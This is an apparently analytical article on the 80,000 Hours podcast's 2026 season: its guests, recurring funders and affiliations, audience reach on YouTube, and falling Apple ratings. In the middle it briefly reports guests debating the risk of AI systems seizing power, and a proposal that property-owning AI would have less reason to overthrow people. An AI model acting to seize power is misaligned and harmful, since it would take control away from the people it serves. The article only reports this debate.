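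Some episodes about AI also covered topics that could interest people who do not already care about it. In early April, Wiblin discussed leaked documents suggesting that Meta earned about a tenth of its revenue from adverts for scams and banned goods. He finished by arguing that governments should regulate AI companies as strictly as they regulate banks. This is much like the route Lerner described, but it took only a few minutes. The Meta story also appeared on YouTube as a separate video.

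Richard Moulange's interview was harder to find by chance. It included about 13 minutes on universal vaccines and antivirals, but that discussion came almost two hours in, and PLAY PODCASTS lists the episode as "Could a biologist armed with AI kill a billion people?"

Many of the guests had been on the show before. Ord and Greenberg had each given at least four earlier interviews, and Will MacAskill made his sixth appearance in April. MacAskill, Davidson and Rose Hadshar, another 2026 guest, all worked at the research group Forethought. Two autumn guests, Max Nadeau and Luke Muehlhauser, were from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

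The show's first debate was between Grace and Davidson. Grace argued that AI seizing power was more likely and worse than a small group of people using AI to seize it, while Davidson thought the two risks were comparable. They agreed that slowing AI down would be good, and neither represented listeners who doubted both dangers.

Goldstein's proposal was more unexpected. He thinks an AI that can earn money and own property has less reason to overthrow people, because it has something to lose. But he assumes that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours, which many sceptics dispute.

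On the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours says the show's guests range "from academics and activists to entrepreneurs and policymakers". The 2026 guests fit that description, though their jobs varied more than their views on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Revanur is an activist, Goldstein is an academic, and Tom Milton, who discussed how to verify an agreement between America and China, runs a hardware lab.

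A listener, HillaryfromCanada, thought that mostly white, middle-class men from rich countries dominated the discussion of AI risk, and asked to hear from people of other regions, faiths, ages and occupations. Hutchinson agreed that AI risk was a large subject that would take much more work to understand, but didn't promise any particular guests.

The show did cover more of the world in 2026, often through American experts. Charap, of the research institute RAND, explained Russia's motives, and Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, explained Beijing's. In the global health compilation, the malaria expert James Tibenderana said that using AI to eradicate the disease would take much better data. His comments came from an older interview and were about what AI might do for poorer countries rather than what people there fear from it.

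### Who are the new viewers?

Wiblin's argument about YouTube depends on who is watching. If most viewers had never thought about AGI, a familiar interview could do a lot of good, but if they already watched several AI channels, it would mostly repeat what they knew. 80,000 Hours has published total viewing time but apparently nothing about its viewers' jobs, ages or earlier interest in AI. Hutchinson said that the people the show could reach on YouTube might be much worse for its purposes than those it reached elsewhere.

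In August 2026, nine months after the exchange with Lerner, De Santis advertised for someone to take on projects that "currently fall between the cracks", including evaluating the impact of episodes. It seems nobody had been clearly responsible for that evaluation.

The show's ratings on Apple Podcasts are a small clue. In late May 2026, the show averaged 4.7 out of 5 from 310 ratings. By 24 November, it averaged 4.4 from 375. If nobody had changed or removed a rating, the 65 new ones averaged about three stars. Apple keeps separate ratings for each country, so this estimate holds only if both figures came from the same country's page.

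Three stars is low for a podcast. Some of the new ratings may have come from old fans who were tired of AI, but they may equally have come from people who found the show after the Hugging Face attack and thought it alarmist. In that case, the podcast was reaching people who did not already share its concerns about AI.

80,000 Hours could test Lerner's theory with its existing episodes. Each interview has its own short link to the website, so the team could check whether people who arrived from the Ukraine interview went on to read or play anything about AI, and compare them with people who arrived from an AI explainer.
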